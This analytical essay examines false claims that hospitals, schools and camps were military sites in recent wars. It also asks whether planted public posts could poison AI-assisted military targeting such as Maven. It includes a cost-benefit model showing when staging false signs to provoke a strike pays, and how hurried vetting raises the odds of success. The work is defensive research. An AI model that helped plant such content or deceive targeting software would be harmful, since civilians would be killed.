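After Minab, that person has a strong reason to side with the newer material. Suppose public sources contradict the database on 50 sites. If the database is out of date on all of them, an analyst who always believes the public sources will correct 50 errors. If an adversary planted the contradicting material on ten of those sites, the same analyst will correct 40 errors and create ten.

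A planted report could also do harm by preventing a warning. If a former barracks is now a shelter, the software ought to flag the old label as out of date. But if false posts claim that soldiers are still there, the public material will seem to match the old label. The software may then find no inconsistency, and an analyst may count the match as confirmation.

Public evidence that has built up over years is much harder to fake than a new claim that fighters have just arrived. The Minab school had left traces over about ten years in satellite archives, on its own website and in a business directory, many of them from long before anyone was planning a strike. Public sources are therefore most useful for showing that a place has long been civilian, and least useful for showing whether its use has just changed. The reported reforms rely on them for both, and no rule for treating the two differently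 has been made public.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases by itself, so a stale entry stays wrong until a person fixes it. The same limit prevents a false post from changing an entry without human help. But if a hurried analyst accepts the post and changes the entry, the new label will have the authority of the official database, and deleting the post will not remove it.

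## False claims of military use in recent wars

At Minab, a school stayed on a target list without anyone lying about it. In several other wars, people claimed, falsely or without evidence, that fighters were using a hospital, a school or a camp. Such a claim can cause an attack by convincing the people who choose targets, or it can excuse an attack they made for other reasons. Only a claim that causes an attack shows that poisoning works, but both kinds are often worded the same way.

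Dates are the easiest way to tell whether a false claim prompted an attack or only served to excuse it. A claim that first appeared after an attack can't have caused it, but an earlier claim may also have been an excuse, prepared after the attacker had picked the target. To establish a cause, an investigator would need evidence that the people who chose the target had seen the claim and relied on it, which armed forces rarely release.

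### The maternity hospital in Mariupol

Russia's statements about Mariupol are the best-known example of a claim of military use made before an attack. On March 7, 2022, during the siege of the Ukrainian city, Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, told the Security Council that local inhabitants had reported Ukrainian radicals forcing out the staff of a maternity clinic and setting up a firing site there. According to VOA's *Russia's Top Diplomat Gaslights Victims of Mariupol Maternity Ward Attack*, a foreign ministry spokeswoman made the same claim just before the maternity ward was attacked. Neither offered evidence.

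On March 9 an air strike wrecked a working maternity and children's hospital in the city. It killed three people and injured about 17, and a pregnant woman and her baby later died.

The next day, Russian officials gave two incompatible explanations. Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said fighters from the Azov battalion, a Ukrainian unit with far-right origins, had made the hospital their base and that no women, children or staff had been there for a long time (Interfax, *Mariupol maternity hospital was radical Azov battalion's base*). The defence ministry said its aircraft had not attacked any ground targets in the Mariupol area and that Ukraine had staged the incident (Interfax, *Russian troops did not hit hospital in Mariupol; it's Kyiv's information provocation*, 2022).

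Experts from the OSCE, a security organization to which both countries belong, checked the evidence for military use. A Russian press report had included a photograph of a tank and armed people outside what it called the maternity hospital, and a video of a soldier on a roof with an anti-tank missile. The experts compared both with satellite images and found no matching building within a kilometre of the hospital. They concluded that Russia had attacked the hospital deliberately and that those responsible had committed a war crime.

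The claim may have been about a different hospital from the one that was hit. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, distinguishes maternity hospital No. 1 from city hospital No. 3, which includes a children's clinic. The strike hit No. 3. If pilots had been acting on a report about No. 1, they should not have bombed No. 3.

Some journalists and analysts concluded that Russia had announced the attack in advance. The mismatch makes it somewhat more likely that officials had a general excuse ready and used it for whichever hospital was hit. A false tip from an informant could also have reached both the diplomats and the air force, but no public evidence shows that one did. Mariupol is a poor example of an outsider deceiving an army, because the attacker's own government was spreading the claim.

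### The drug treatment centre in Kabul

On the evening of March 16, 2026, Pakistani aircraft struck the Omid drug rehabilitation hospital in Kabul as patients were leaving Ramadan prayers. The UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) verified at least 269 deaths, nearly all of them patients, in *Cross-border civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2026). The mission requires at least three different and independent types of source to verify a casualty. The Taliban authorities reported more than 411 deaths.

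The same day, Pakistan's information ministry posted on X that the country had hit "military installations" and "terrorist support infrastructure", according to Reuters (2026). In comments carried by Fox News, a Pakistani spokesman then insisted that there were "no civilian hospitals in Camp Phoenix", the former NATO base where the centre stands. He suggested that exploding weapons stores might explain reports of damage to a rehabilitation facility. In April, Pakistan's embassy told UNAMA that the buildings around the ammunition stores were intact.

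The embassy also said secondary explosions in Pakistan's own footage proved the aircraft had hit ammunition. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed videos of the attack, including one posted by Pakistan's information minister, and saw no sign of the secondary explosions typical of an ammunition depot. It also judged that the facility lacked the space to store bulk ammunition safely.

In July, Amnesty International's *Pakistan's Kabul air strikes on drug rehab centre may amount to war crime* reached the same conclusion from more than 60 photographs and videos and 11 interviews. The two investigations are not fully independent, since both used the minister's video and satellite images from March 23. But Pakistan released footage to prove its case, and the fact that this footage does not support it is strong evidence against the claim.

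Several people told Amnesty International that Taliban security personnel used one of the areas hit, which also held food supplies. Human Rights Watch could not establish the purpose of all the other structures on the old base. Neither detail comes close to showing that a 2,000-bed treatment centre was an ammunition depot.

The source of Pakistan's description of the site is still unclear. Amnesty International identified at least one of the munitions as a precision-guided bomb, so the aircraft probably hit what it was aiming at, and any mistake was probably in the intelligence about the site. The centre opened in 2016, but the spokesman was still using the base's old name ten years later. An outdated record, as at Minab, could explain that, but so could a false tip or a depot that Pakistan invented after the attack. Pakistan says it chose the target based on "credible intelligence", which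 it has not published.

As at Minab, public sources showed that the site was civilian. Al Jazeera had filmed patients at the centre for a 2023 documentary, a sign above the main gate identified it, and a satellite image from three days before the attack showed large groups of people in the grounds.

### Excuses made after an attack

In Myanmar, claims of military use have often come after the attack. On December 10, 2025, a military jet bombed the general hospital in Mrauk-U, Rakhine state. *Deadly airstrike on a hospital in Mrauk-U (Rakhine State, Myanmar)* (2025), a statement from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, reported at least 30 civilian deaths and more than 70 injuries, with dozens of children among the casualties. It appeared to be the deadliest attack on a healthcare facility in the country since 2021.

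*Myanmar's military junta says hospital it bombed killing dozens was used* (Fouda, 2025) reports that three days later the junta said armed groups had been using the hospital as a base. *Myanmar junta denies killing civilians in hospital strike* (EWN, 2025) quotes a state newspaper calling the dead and injured "terrorists and their supporters". The junta may have believed before the attack that armed groups were using the hospital, but its public statement came too late to have caused the attack.

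Myanmar Witness (2025), a group that investigates the conflict from open sources, found that pro-junta sources gave conflicting accounts of an air strike on a school in Tabayin in May 2025. They variously disputed the death toll, denied that there had been an air strike, blamed a resistance drone and implied that the school had been making bombs. These claims can't all be true, though each source may have believed its own.

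Anonymous accounts can supply an excuse for an attack within hours. On November 18, 2024, Myanmar's junta bombed a camp for displaced people in Pekon township. The same day, a Telegram channel with about 1,400 subscribers claimed that resistance fighters had been sheltering there. KIC's fact-checkers judged the claim false in *False Claims That PDF Fighters Staying In Bombed IDP Camp*. Only about 400 people had viewed the post when they checked it.

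In June 2025, an Iranian missile directly hit a surgical building at the Soroka Medical Center in the Israeli city of Beersheba. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran had destroyed a nearby military headquarters and that the blast had caused only superficial damage to what he called a "military hospital" treating soldiers. Soroka did treat soldiers, but a hospital doesn't lose its legal protection by treating wounded soldiers.

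On October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Afghan officials then said that Taliban fighters had been inside, which the charity denied. The US military's investigation concluded instead that the crew had mistaken the hospital for a government building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized, because the hospital roughly matched its description. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list.

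By that account, the claim was an excuse. But the Associated Press reported that, days before the attack, American analysts suspected a Pakistani operative of using the hospital to coordinate Taliban activity. The charity also said that an American official had asked it two days before the attack whether large numbers of Taliban were "holed up" there. The inquiry did not find that these suspicions led to the attack. Even so, they show that an attacker may have heard a claim before it became public.

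A false belief that a hospital is being used for military purposes can also come from misreading something real. In August 2025, Israeli fire killed about 20 people, including five journalists, at Nasser Hospital in Gaza. According to Israel's initial inquiry, troops had spotted a camera that Hamas was using to watch them. The news agency Reuters found that the camera was its own and had been supplying a live video feed from the hospital.

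Some attackers simply deny what happened. The World Health Organization reported that more than 460 people were killed at the Saudi Maternity Hospital in El Fasher, Sudan, in October 2025, after the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, captured the city. The group denied the killings.

### Telegram channels that named places to bomb

Some of the strongest evidence that a public claim might cause an attack comes from Myanmar in the summer of 2024. Pro-junta commentators urged the air force to bomb northern areas that resistance groups had captured. The Myanmar Internet Project's *All That Needs to Be Left Standing Is the Land* (2024) lists 26 such posts from June 29 to July 24.

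On June 30, a propagandist called Kyaw Swar wrote on Telegram that many soldiers of the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), an ethnic armed group, were receiving treatment at Kunlong hospital. He said there were no civilians there and called it the best time to bomb. His claim about the soldiers may have been true, but it would not have made the hospital a lawful target. An AI agent that reported "MNDAA soldiers at Kunlong hospital" would have left out that the soldiers were patients, the one detail that showed why the army should not attack.

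The list includes no attack on Kunlong hospital. Several posts did call for the bombing of Laukkai, a city the MNDAA held, and in August the air force struck it at least twice in one night. The group's spokesman told AFP that one strike hit a hospital. But the posts called for attacks on the whole city and did not mention that hospital, so they are weak evidence that anyone chose it because of what they read online.

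In May 2024, pro-junta channels called for action against the village of Ywar Shay and labelled some of its residents supporters of terrorists. Three days later, soldiers reportedly burned the village, and five civilians died.

Even a gap of three days doesn't prove that a post caused an attack. If an air force was going to bomb four in ten towns in a region anyway, channels that named 20 of the region's towns at random would seem to have predicted about eight attacks. A better test would compare places the channels named with similar places they didn't.

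Some of the commentators also had military connections. Myanmar Internet Project says one of them, Ko Thet, was a lieutenant colonel and another, Kyaw Swar, was also an officer. They may have been repeating what colleagues had already told them was coming, in which case the attack plans would have caused the posts.

The commentators thought they had influence. On July 3 one of them, Thazin Oo, wrote that the authorities seemed to be listening to her channel. Others ran polls on whether to bomb particular towns. Myanmar Internet Project writes that the poll results are "believed to have influenced" the junta's decision to go ahead with air strikes, but it gives no evidence from anyone involved in that decision.

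There is better evidence that such channels can endanger individuals. Myanmar Witness' *Pro-SAC Digital Offensive* describes how pro-junta channels called for the arrest of people who had mourned the victims of an air strike, and published their personal details. The report links such posts to later arrests. These arrests don't show that the posts influenced bombing, because police can act on a name and address much more easily than an air force can act on a rumour about a building.

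### Claims aimed at the public

The fake evidence about Al-Shifa, Gaza's largest hospital, was probably meant to persuade the public. In a video posted in November 2023, a woman in a white coat said she was a nurse there and that Hamas had taken over the hospital and was withholding fuel and medicine. Israel's foreign ministry shared the video on its Arabic-language account. One post of it on November 12 drew almost 17 million views, according to SBS News' *From Pallywood to US troops*.

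In one video, a woman presented as a nurse accused Hamas of occupying Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Doctors at the hospital said they did not know her, according to Misbar's *Israel’s Fabrication Unveiled* (2023). France 24's *Video of ‘nurse’ denouncing Hamas occupation of Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza* (2023) found that the video was most likely staged. Some people who doubted the video wrongly identified the woman as an Israeli influencer, who denied being her. The woman's real identity remained unconfirmed, according to Haag's *No, this video of an alleged nurse in al-Shifa Hospital* (2023).

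The video can't have been the source of the accusation against Al-Shifa, because the Israeli military had already presented its case in late October, with an illustration of a supposed Hamas command centre under the hospital. Israeli forces began their operation against the hospital on November 14, days after the video appeared. The video may have made the operation easier to defend, but nobody has measured that.

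Another clip supposedly showed Israeli troops discovering an armoury inside Al-Shifa. Atienza (2023) found in *Video Claims To Show IDF Troops Discovering Armory In Al-Shifa Hospital* that the clip had been online since August, before the war started, and that people were sharing it before Israel captured the hospital.

Exposing these fakes did not settle whether Hamas had used the hospital for military purposes. In December 2023, The Washington Post found that the evidence Israel had published did not establish that Hamas had a command centre there. A US intelligence assessment made public in January 2024 concluded that Hamas had used the complex to direct some of its forces, store some weapons and hold a few hostages. Both findings can be right, because Hamas could have used the hospital in these ways without having its headquarters there.

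An unproven accusation disrupted a Beirut hospital without any strike on it. On October 21, 2024, Israel's military spokesman said that Hezbollah was hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and gold in a bunker under Al-Sahel Hospital. He said Israel would not attack the hospital, but its staff evacuated it anyway, and patients temporarily lost access to it. The hospital's director denied the claim and invited in reporters, who saw no bunker.

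In Syria, Russian officials and sympathetic commentators spent years smearing an entire organization, the White Helmets, whose volunteers dug people out of bombed buildings. They described the volunteers as terrorists or as actors in staged rescues. More than 200 volunteers died in the war. It is hard to connect the smear to the choice of any one target, but it may have made the deaths easier for some people to ignore.

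Attacks on Syrian hospitals suggest that attackers often did not need a false claim of military use. Many hospitals gave their coordinates to the United Nations, which passed them to Russia and others so that their forces would avoid the hospitals. Several were bombed anyway. A UN inquiry concluded in 2020 that the Syrian government or its allies had very probably carried out some of the attacks on such protected sites. If the attackers knew these were hospitals, better information would not have prevented the attacks.

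### Genuine posts that preceded strikes

Armies use public posts to find targets. In 2015 General Hawk Carlisle, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, said airmen in Florida had noticed a post by an Islamic State fighter at a headquarters building. American aircraft bombed the building about 22 hours later. That was years before language models could search the internet, so the process may be much faster now.

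In August 2022, a pro-Russian journalist posted photographs from a base of the Wagner mercenary group in Popasna, an occupied town in eastern Ukraine. One showed a street address. Ukrainian forces struck the base within days, and a Ukrainian official credited the journalist with revealing its location. The address and the timing make this account believable, although officials may prefer to credit a careless journalist when the real source is a spy or an intercepted call.

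The evidence is weaker for the Retroville shopping centre in Kyiv, where a Russian strike killed at least eight people in March 2022. Ukraine's security service detained a man who it said had posted a TikTok video of military vehicles near the building. But Russia released drone footage that it said showed a rocket launcher firing nearby and then driving to the shopping centre. If the footage is genuine, Russia could have chosen the target without seeing the TikTok video.

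*Why is the ICRC concerned by 'harmful information' in war?* (Rizk, 2024), by an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, also counts true information as harmful if someone spreads it to gain a tactical advantage or cause harm. That would include a malicious post revealing where soldiers are, but not the careless post from Popasna.

These cases show that public posts can reach people who order attacks, but they don't show that a false post would be as effective. Ukraine could have checked the Popasna photographs by using a drone or satellite to confirm that there were soldiers at the address. Drone or satellite images would be much less useful for checking a claim about who is inside a clinic.

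Public maps caused similar alarm in late February and early March 2022, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion, when people on social media warned that someone was adding tags to Google Maps to mark targets in Ukraine for Russian air strikes. Google removed the places, photographs and reviews that users had added in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus since the invasion began, and temporarily blocked new ones. It also switched off live traffic information in Ukraine, which could have revealed where people were gathering or troops were moving.

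The alarm did not prove that any Russian pilot had used a tag. An informant could send coordinates to a missile crew in a private message and would have little reason to post them on a public map. A more plausible danger was a false tag labeling a shelter as a barracks, particularly if software later treated the map as an independent source. Google's response would have limited both risks, but it also prevented genuine users from marking new shelters and clinics.

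### When a hospital really is in military use

Despite the many false claims, fighters do sometimes use hospitals. UNAMA, which recorded the deaths at the Omid centre, also documented Taliban forces using a school and a hospital for military purposes. In Myanmar, about 100 government soldiers occupied a township hospital in Rakhine state on March 5, 2024, according to Insecurity Insight's *Attacks on Health Care in Myanmar* (2024). An analyst who automatically dismissed claims of military use would have rejected both reports.

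Russia accused Ukrainian fighters of taking over a maternity hospital in Mariupol. Truth Hounds (2022), a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, later found strong reasons to believe that Russian troops and their local allies had confined civilians in a hospital in the city and used them as human shields.

Some claims of military use in Gaza have been false, while others appear to have been true. In June 2025, Israel's military took journalists to a tunnel under the European Hospital in Khan Younis, where it said it had found the body of the Hamas commander Mohammed Sinwar. Hamas later confirmed his death. Critics questioned parts of Israel's account, but the claim that there was a tunnel under the hospital was probably true.

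Dismissing a true report can also endanger patients. If soldiers have moved into a hospital, its staff may need outside pressure to get them out. The staff's appeals for help could look exactly like planted posts, and the hospital may be at greater risk if the other side believes them.

Officials can also dismiss true reports of an attack as disinformation. Russia's defence ministry called the Mariupol bombing a staged provocation, and Pakistan's embassy described accounts of the Kabul deaths as part of a misinformation campaign. An AI agent that lowered its confidence in any report a government called fake would have discounted reports of both attacks, even though they are well documented.

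### Whether a planted post has ever misled a targeting system

None of the investigations described here traced an attack to an AI system that had labelled a civilian site a target because of planted public content. However, most of the investigators worked from rubble, videos and interviews, so they could not have seen how the attacker's software had labelled the building.

Confirming such a case would require the original post, evidence that it was planted, a record of the system retrieving it, and the target file that used the result. The post and the evidence of planting might be public, but the retrieval record and target file would normally be secret, and software may not keep a record of every page that influenced a summary. If the strike never took place, the public might not know that the site had been labeled a military target.

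The people involved would also have reasons to keep quiet. A successful deceiver would want to use the method again, and the deceived army may never find out. An army that did find out might hide it to avoid revealing its sources. An army might also blame a planted post for its own carelessness, so even an official admission of having been deceived would need supporting evidence.

Secrecy can fail, as it did at Minab, where journalists and anonymous insiders revealed the outdated records. If a planted post led to a strike that killed many people, it might eventually be exposed in the same way, but a post that sent an aid convoy on a longer route, or put a clinic on a list that no commander acted on, probably would not be.

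## Staging content to provoke a strike and publicize it

Someone who plants a false report about a clinic may want to turn people against the army that acts on it. If the army believes the report, bombs the building and kills patients, the deceiver can publish pictures of the dead within the hour.

In this strategy, the deceiver makes a civilian site look military, the opposing army strikes it and kills civilians, and the deceiver quickly publicizes the deaths. Most of what the deceiver publishes may be true, since the army did kill those civilians. The best evidence of the earlier deception may be in a target file that the army keeps secret.

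A force that uses civilians as shields wants the enemy to know about them and hold fire, whereas a force trying to provoke a strike wants the enemy to overlook them. Colonel Joseph Scrocca, a spokesman for the US-led coalition against the Islamic State (ISIS), drew this distinction in March 2017. He said ISIS was smuggling civilians into buildings out of sight, "trying to bait the coalition to attack" and benefit from the outcry. *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation* (Cronk, 2017) reports that a video from the day before showed fighters forcing people into a building, killing one who resisted, and then fighting from it. The video is strong evidence that ISIS put civilians in danger, but it can't show whether the fighters hoped to attract a strike or prevent one.

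Faking the aftermath of a strike requires no real strike or victims. Investigators can expose such a fake, like the generated pictures of burning American ships, by showing that the harm never happened. After a provoked strike, the harm is real, so investigators have to find out why the army attacked.

### When provocation pays

A simple inequality, offered only as an illustration, shows when the strategy is worth trying for someone who counts dead civilians as a gain:

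pV > C + dL

Here p is the chance that the false sign leads to a strike, V is the value of the publicity, C is the cost of the attempt, d is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if exposed. Suppose, with made-up values, that V = 100, C = 1, d = 0.5 and L = 6. The right-hand side is then 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4. If p is 0.05, the left-hand side is 5, so a provoker who fails 19 times out of 20 still gains on average. If p is 0.025, the left-hand side is 2.5 and the provoker loses on average. The break-even point is a 4 percent chance of a strike.

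Faster targeting with fewer checks could push p past that point. Suppose targeting staff see a fifth of the planted signs and label half of those sites as military. Vetting then stops three-quarters of the false labels, and commanders strike the rest. This gives p = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.025. If hurried reviewers stop only half of the false labels, p doubles to 0.05. Faster targeting also gives people less time to expose a lie, since a post that moderators would delete by evening can still cause a strike in the afternoon.

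AI could also lower p if software detected that a new claim contradicted years of older evidence about a building. No army has published an estimate of p, and outsiders have no good way to make one.

The inequality also rests on the questionable assumption that the provoker risks exposure even when no strike follows. Investigators seldom study a building that nobody bombed. If the provoker risks exposure only after a strike, the condition becomes p(V − dL) > C. With the same numbers, the provoker then expects to gain whenever p is above about 1 percent, so even the more careful reviewers in the example would not deter provocation.

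### How provocation is supposed to work

Political scientists have studied provocation mainly as a strategy of terrorism. Kydd and Walter list it as one of five such strategies, along with attrition, intimidation, spoiling and outbidding, and define it as an attempt to induce the enemy to respond with indiscriminate violence.

*The Propaganda of the Deed* (Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson, 2007) formally models provocation. In the model, an extremist faction competes with a more moderate one for the support of the same population. The extremists can attack the government in the hope that its response will radicalize people. The response can do this by damaging the economy or by changing what people believe about the government's motives.

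Bayes' rule shows how a strike might change those beliefs. Suppose residents think there is a 50 percent chance that the army cares about their lives. Suppose also that a caring army would hit a crowded shelter in 5 percent of campaigns and an uncaring one in 20 percent. After one such strike, residents should put the chance that the army doesn't care at 80 percent (0.20 ÷ 0.25).

Suppose they learn that someone faked signs good enough to fool almost any army, so that a caring army would have struck 50 percent of the time and an uncaring one 60 percent. The strike should then raise their estimate that the army is uncaring from 50 percent to only about 55 percent. Exposing the fakery therefore removes most of what the extremists gained from changed beliefs, but the shelter is still destroyed, and the extremists may keep any support that the destruction itself brought them.

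In the model, provocation may or may not succeed. A group might avoid it partly because a forceful response could destroy the group. *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (Carter 2012) argues that because groups are much weaker than governments, they must anticipate how each tactic will affect the government's response, and may choose tactics either to provoke that response or to avoid it. A false target changes this calculation because the bombs would fall on a building where the group has no fighters.

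### Whom civilians blame

The value of the publicity, V, depends on whether people blame the army that dropped the bomb. Condra and Shapiro studied this in Iraq in *Who Takes the Blame?*, using data on the precise location of violence from 2004 through 2009. Insurgent attacks tended to rise after coalition forces killed civilians and to fall after insurgents did. The fall did not appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support. In the paper's 2010 version, the effect lasted less than four weeks and was strongest in mixed and highly urban districts.

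So in Iraq a provoker who was found out could have lost support, except in the places where the provoker was already popular.

For *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013) surveyed 204 villages in five mostly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. People in a war zone have good reason not to tell a stranger which side they support, so the researchers used endorsement experiments. They asked villagers about policies such as prison reform, and told randomly chosen groups that the Taliban or ISAF, the NATO-led force, supported the policy. Higher approval when interviewers mention the Taliban suggests that villagers support the Taliban, without requiring anyone to say so.

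Villagers harmed by ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more, but harm from the Taliban did not increase support for ISAF. If other populations react like this, L may be small for a provoker whose own community forgives it. In a 2014 summary for LSE, however, the researchers reported suggestive evidence that small aid programmes for people harmed by ISAF had won back much of the support that had gone to the Taliban.

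Changes in attitude may not lead to more fighting. Jacob Shapiro estimated that in an average-sized Afghan district, avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack over the next six weeks, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. But *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found no evidence that incidents outside an area, such as errant air strikes, increased violence within it, and concluded that propaganda did not explain the Afghan pattern. It found no similar reaction in Iraq, where Condra and Shapiro measured an increase in violence that faded within weeks.

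People seem to have reacted much more to violence near them than to news of violence elsewhere, which is a serious problem for the idea that pictures of a bombed clinic will bring in recruits across a country. However, these studies mostly predate the spread of smartphones in both countries, and none of them separately examined deliberately provoked strikes.

A provoker may also care more about foreign governments and voters than about local recruits. Schlesinger points out in *Does provocation work?* that earlier studies had tested provocation only among the population that shared the terrorists' grievances. If the provoker wants the attacking country to stop bombing, the effect on that country's own public may matter most.

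### The Baghdad raid of March 2006

Publicity can have a large effect within the attacking army itself, as a raid in Baghdad shows. On the evening of March 26, 2006, about 50 Iraqi special operations troops, supported by American forces, entered a compound in the north-east of the city to look for a kidnapped dental technician. The raid became known as Operation Valhalla.

The US military said the troops had come under fire, killed 16 suspected insurgents, detained 18 people, freed a hostage and found weapons, including 32 assault rifles. Followers of the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr said the dead were innocent people at prayer, according to Stars and Stripes' *Conflicting stories reported in deadly raid near Baghdad* (2006).

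The best-known American account is in *Information Environment* (2022), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. *How disinformation shut down US special operators* quotes it at length. According to the report, after a US assault force left, someone removed the weapons and rearranged the bodies to look like people massacred while praying. Pictures and a press release then went online. Colonel Kenneth Tovo, the group's commander, recalled that the story was out before the assault force returned to base. The Army barred the unit from operations for 30 days while it investigated.

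If this account is right, a few photographs led the Army to stand down an elite unit for a month. Footage from the soldiers' helmet cameras reportedly supported their version of events. It could have shown where people fell and whether weapons were near them, but probably not what each person had been doing there.

Somebody may well have moved the bodies, but accounts of the staging disagree on where. GAO says they were moved around at the compound, while a 2006 opinion piece in National Review says that within an hour, 20 bodies lay in a mosque nearly two miles away. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqi Police Say U.S.-Led Raid Kills at Least 17 at Shiite Mosque* reports that Iraqi state television showed more than a dozen dead men, at least one of them elderly, in what looked like a prayer room.

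Accounts also differed on whether the site was a mosque. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli said the Iraqi troops had told him "point blank" that it was not, and that the Mustafa mosque was six blocks to the north. The Southeast Missourian's *Iraqi Shiites rage over Sunday raid* reports that journalists at the scene identified it as a Shiite mosque complex. VOA's *Iraqi Commander Contradicts Shi'ite Account of Deadly Raid* (2006) quotes an Iraqi commander who said his men had fought their way in and found no prayer mats.

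The Christian Science Monitor's *True or not, report of 'massacre' angers Iraqis* offers a likely explanation. The building was a husseiniya, a Shiite place for prayer and other religious purposes, and Sadr's militia, the Mahdi Army, controlled it. Worshippers and gunmen could both have been using it.

The identities of the dead matter more than how their bodies were positioned. Long War Journal's *Powerplay* (2006) reports an Iraqi minister's claim that 37 unarmed people were killed, far more than other counts. Iraq Body Count's *6-22 killed in raid on mosque in Ur, Baghdad* lists a cleric in his eighties, three men in their sixties and a teenager among the dead. Kamal Manahi Anbar, a 28-year-old trainee journalist, was also killed. Newswatch's *Iraqi cub reporter was among victims of contentious raid* (2006) reports that he was unarmed and had gone there to interview Shiites displaced by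 violence.

Quite possibly, militiamen fired on the troops, civilians died too, and someone then arranged the bodies to hide the fighting. But the troops came to find a hostage, and by their account they found one, so a false sign did not provoke the attack.

### The Mosul strike of March 2017

The strongest official claim of a lured strike concerns a house in the al-Jadidah district of western Mosul. At 8:24 a.m. on March 17, 2017, coalition aircraft dropped one bomb on two ISIS snipers who, the coalition said, were firing at Iraqi troops from the second floor. The house collapsed on the families sheltering inside.

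Brigadier General Matthew Isler, who led the US inquiry, put the civilian deaths at 105, including four people next door, in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (2017). Witnesses and media reports suggested that another 36 people might have been in the house, but investigators could not establish what had happened to them. Isler wrote that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops watching the house knew that civilians were there.

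The bomb contained 192 pounds of explosive and should have damaged no more than 20 percent of the building. Investigators found residues that did not match the bomb and a crater some distance from where it had hit. They concluded that the bomb had set off explosives that ISIS had placed at the back of the second floor, by a conservative estimate more than four times the amount in the bomb.

At a press briefing, Isler said he believed ISIS had fired from the house to lure an air strike and cause civilian deaths. He cited a conversation the afternoon before, in which fighters told the next-door neighbour to leave and, when he refused, said that whatever happened would be his responsibility. *Pentagon* (Copp, 2017) quotes Isler as saying that the fighters then told him not to leave his house, or they would consider him an enemy. The written summary includes the warning but not the claim that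 ISIS wanted the house bombed.

The warning is weak evidence of a lure, because ISIS had good reason to expect fighting there. The front line had been nearby for three days, and the fighters had been building defensive positions and planting bombs throughout the area. They might have put snipers and explosives in the strongest house on the street only to hold it. Isler said "They put a lot of work into this setup", according to WEIS Radio's *US airstrike in Mosul caused explosion*, but a defence would also have taken work.

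Local people rejected most of the official account. For the Associated Press' *Witnesses* (2017), reporters interviewed seven people, including neighbours and people who had stayed in the house. All said that nobody had forced civilians inside and that ISIS had not rigged the building. Ali Zanoun, one of the two survivors from the house, said he had never seen armed men there. A man whose relatives had died had heard from a neighbour that a single fighter fired a few shots from the roof and ran. After the inquiry reported, other residents told the Associated Press that the house had contained no fighters or explosives, "only families".

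The inquiry found that the families had come to the house voluntarily, at the invitation of a well-known neighbour, as the witnesses had said all along. US officials had first suggested that ISIS might have packed the house with people. Gibbons-Neff notes in *Pentagon Confirms Airstrike Killed More Than 100 Civilians in Mosul* that the final account conflicted with what the coalition's commander had suggested 11 days after the strike.

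The dispute over the explosives is harder to resolve. The crater and residues are physical evidence of a second explosion, and frightened people might not notice everything in a crowded house. But the witnesses said men were staying on both floors above the basement, where they should have noticed hundreds of pounds of explosives. The evidence supports a second explosion fairly well, but not the claim of a lure.

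Even on Isler's account, the sign of military use was genuine, because two snipers were shooting from the house. ISIS also had little need for an elaborate trap. Iraq Body Count recorded 1,254 deaths from air strikes in western Mosul in March and April, so ISIS had many victims to publicize without one.

Mosul is more useful as an example of the conditions in which a lure could work. Bad weather had reduced surveillance, and the strike was the sixth of 81 weapons engagements that day. In December 2016 the US military had begun letting commanders on the ground call in strikes without a layer of vetting by officers in Baghdad. When civilian deaths rose, human rights groups pointed to this change as a cause, but the military said the change had played no role. If the groups were right, it would also have raised p for anyone trying to provoke a strike.

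Amnesty International's *At any cost* found that in western Mosul, ISIS moved civilians into the fighting, trapped them in their homes and used them as shields, while Iraqi and coalition forces did too little to protect them.

### When the accusation of staging is false

The first official Iraqi account of the Mosul strike shifted blame in the other direction. Iraq's Joint Command said that military experts had found no sign of an air strike on the house, and it blamed a huge car bomb, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw. Two months later, the US inquiry confirmed that an American bomb had hit the house. The Iraqi statement would have cleared the coalition of any part in the deaths, though it did not deny that people had died.

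Other accusations deny that there were any victims. After the air strike on the Mariupol maternity hospital in March 2022, press photographs showed a pregnant woman, Marianna Vyshemirsky, walking out of the ruins with blood on her face. Russia's embassy in London posted that she was a beauty blogger playing a part in realistic make-up, and that she had also played a second pregnant woman, whom rescuers had carried out on a stretcher. Vyshemirsky was a blogger, but she was also a patient at the hospital and gave birth within days. The woman on the stretcher was another patient, who later died, as did her baby. Twitter removed the embassy's posts. Vyshemirsky later told the BBC that people had sent her threats.

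In October 2023, social media users denied the deaths of two four-year-olds, one on each side of the Israel-Hamas war. Hamas attackers killed Omar Siman-Tov, an Israeli, and users called him a paid actor. An Israeli air strike killed Omar Bilal al-Banna in Gaza, and users said his body was a doll. Israel's official account on X repeated the claim about the doll, then deleted the post. The BBC confirmed both deaths.

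The "liar's dividend" is the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a politician's scandal and then saw the politician's response. The researchers tested whether falsely claiming "fake news" could help the politician by making people unsure what was true or by rallying supporters against a common opponent.

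Both versions increased support for the politician across party lines. In the 2023 preprint, Schiff and colleagues reported that dismissing a scandal as fake worked better than apologizing or staying silent. It worked against written reports but had little effect against video. In another experiment, a fact-check could eliminate the benefit.

Participants in the experiments doubted video less readily than text, which should somewhat reassure people who film the aftermath of a strike. But the participants were judging American politicians, not people killed in a foreign war, and realistic generated video has since become common. If viewers now doubt video as readily as text, false accusations of staging may work better than they did in the experiments.

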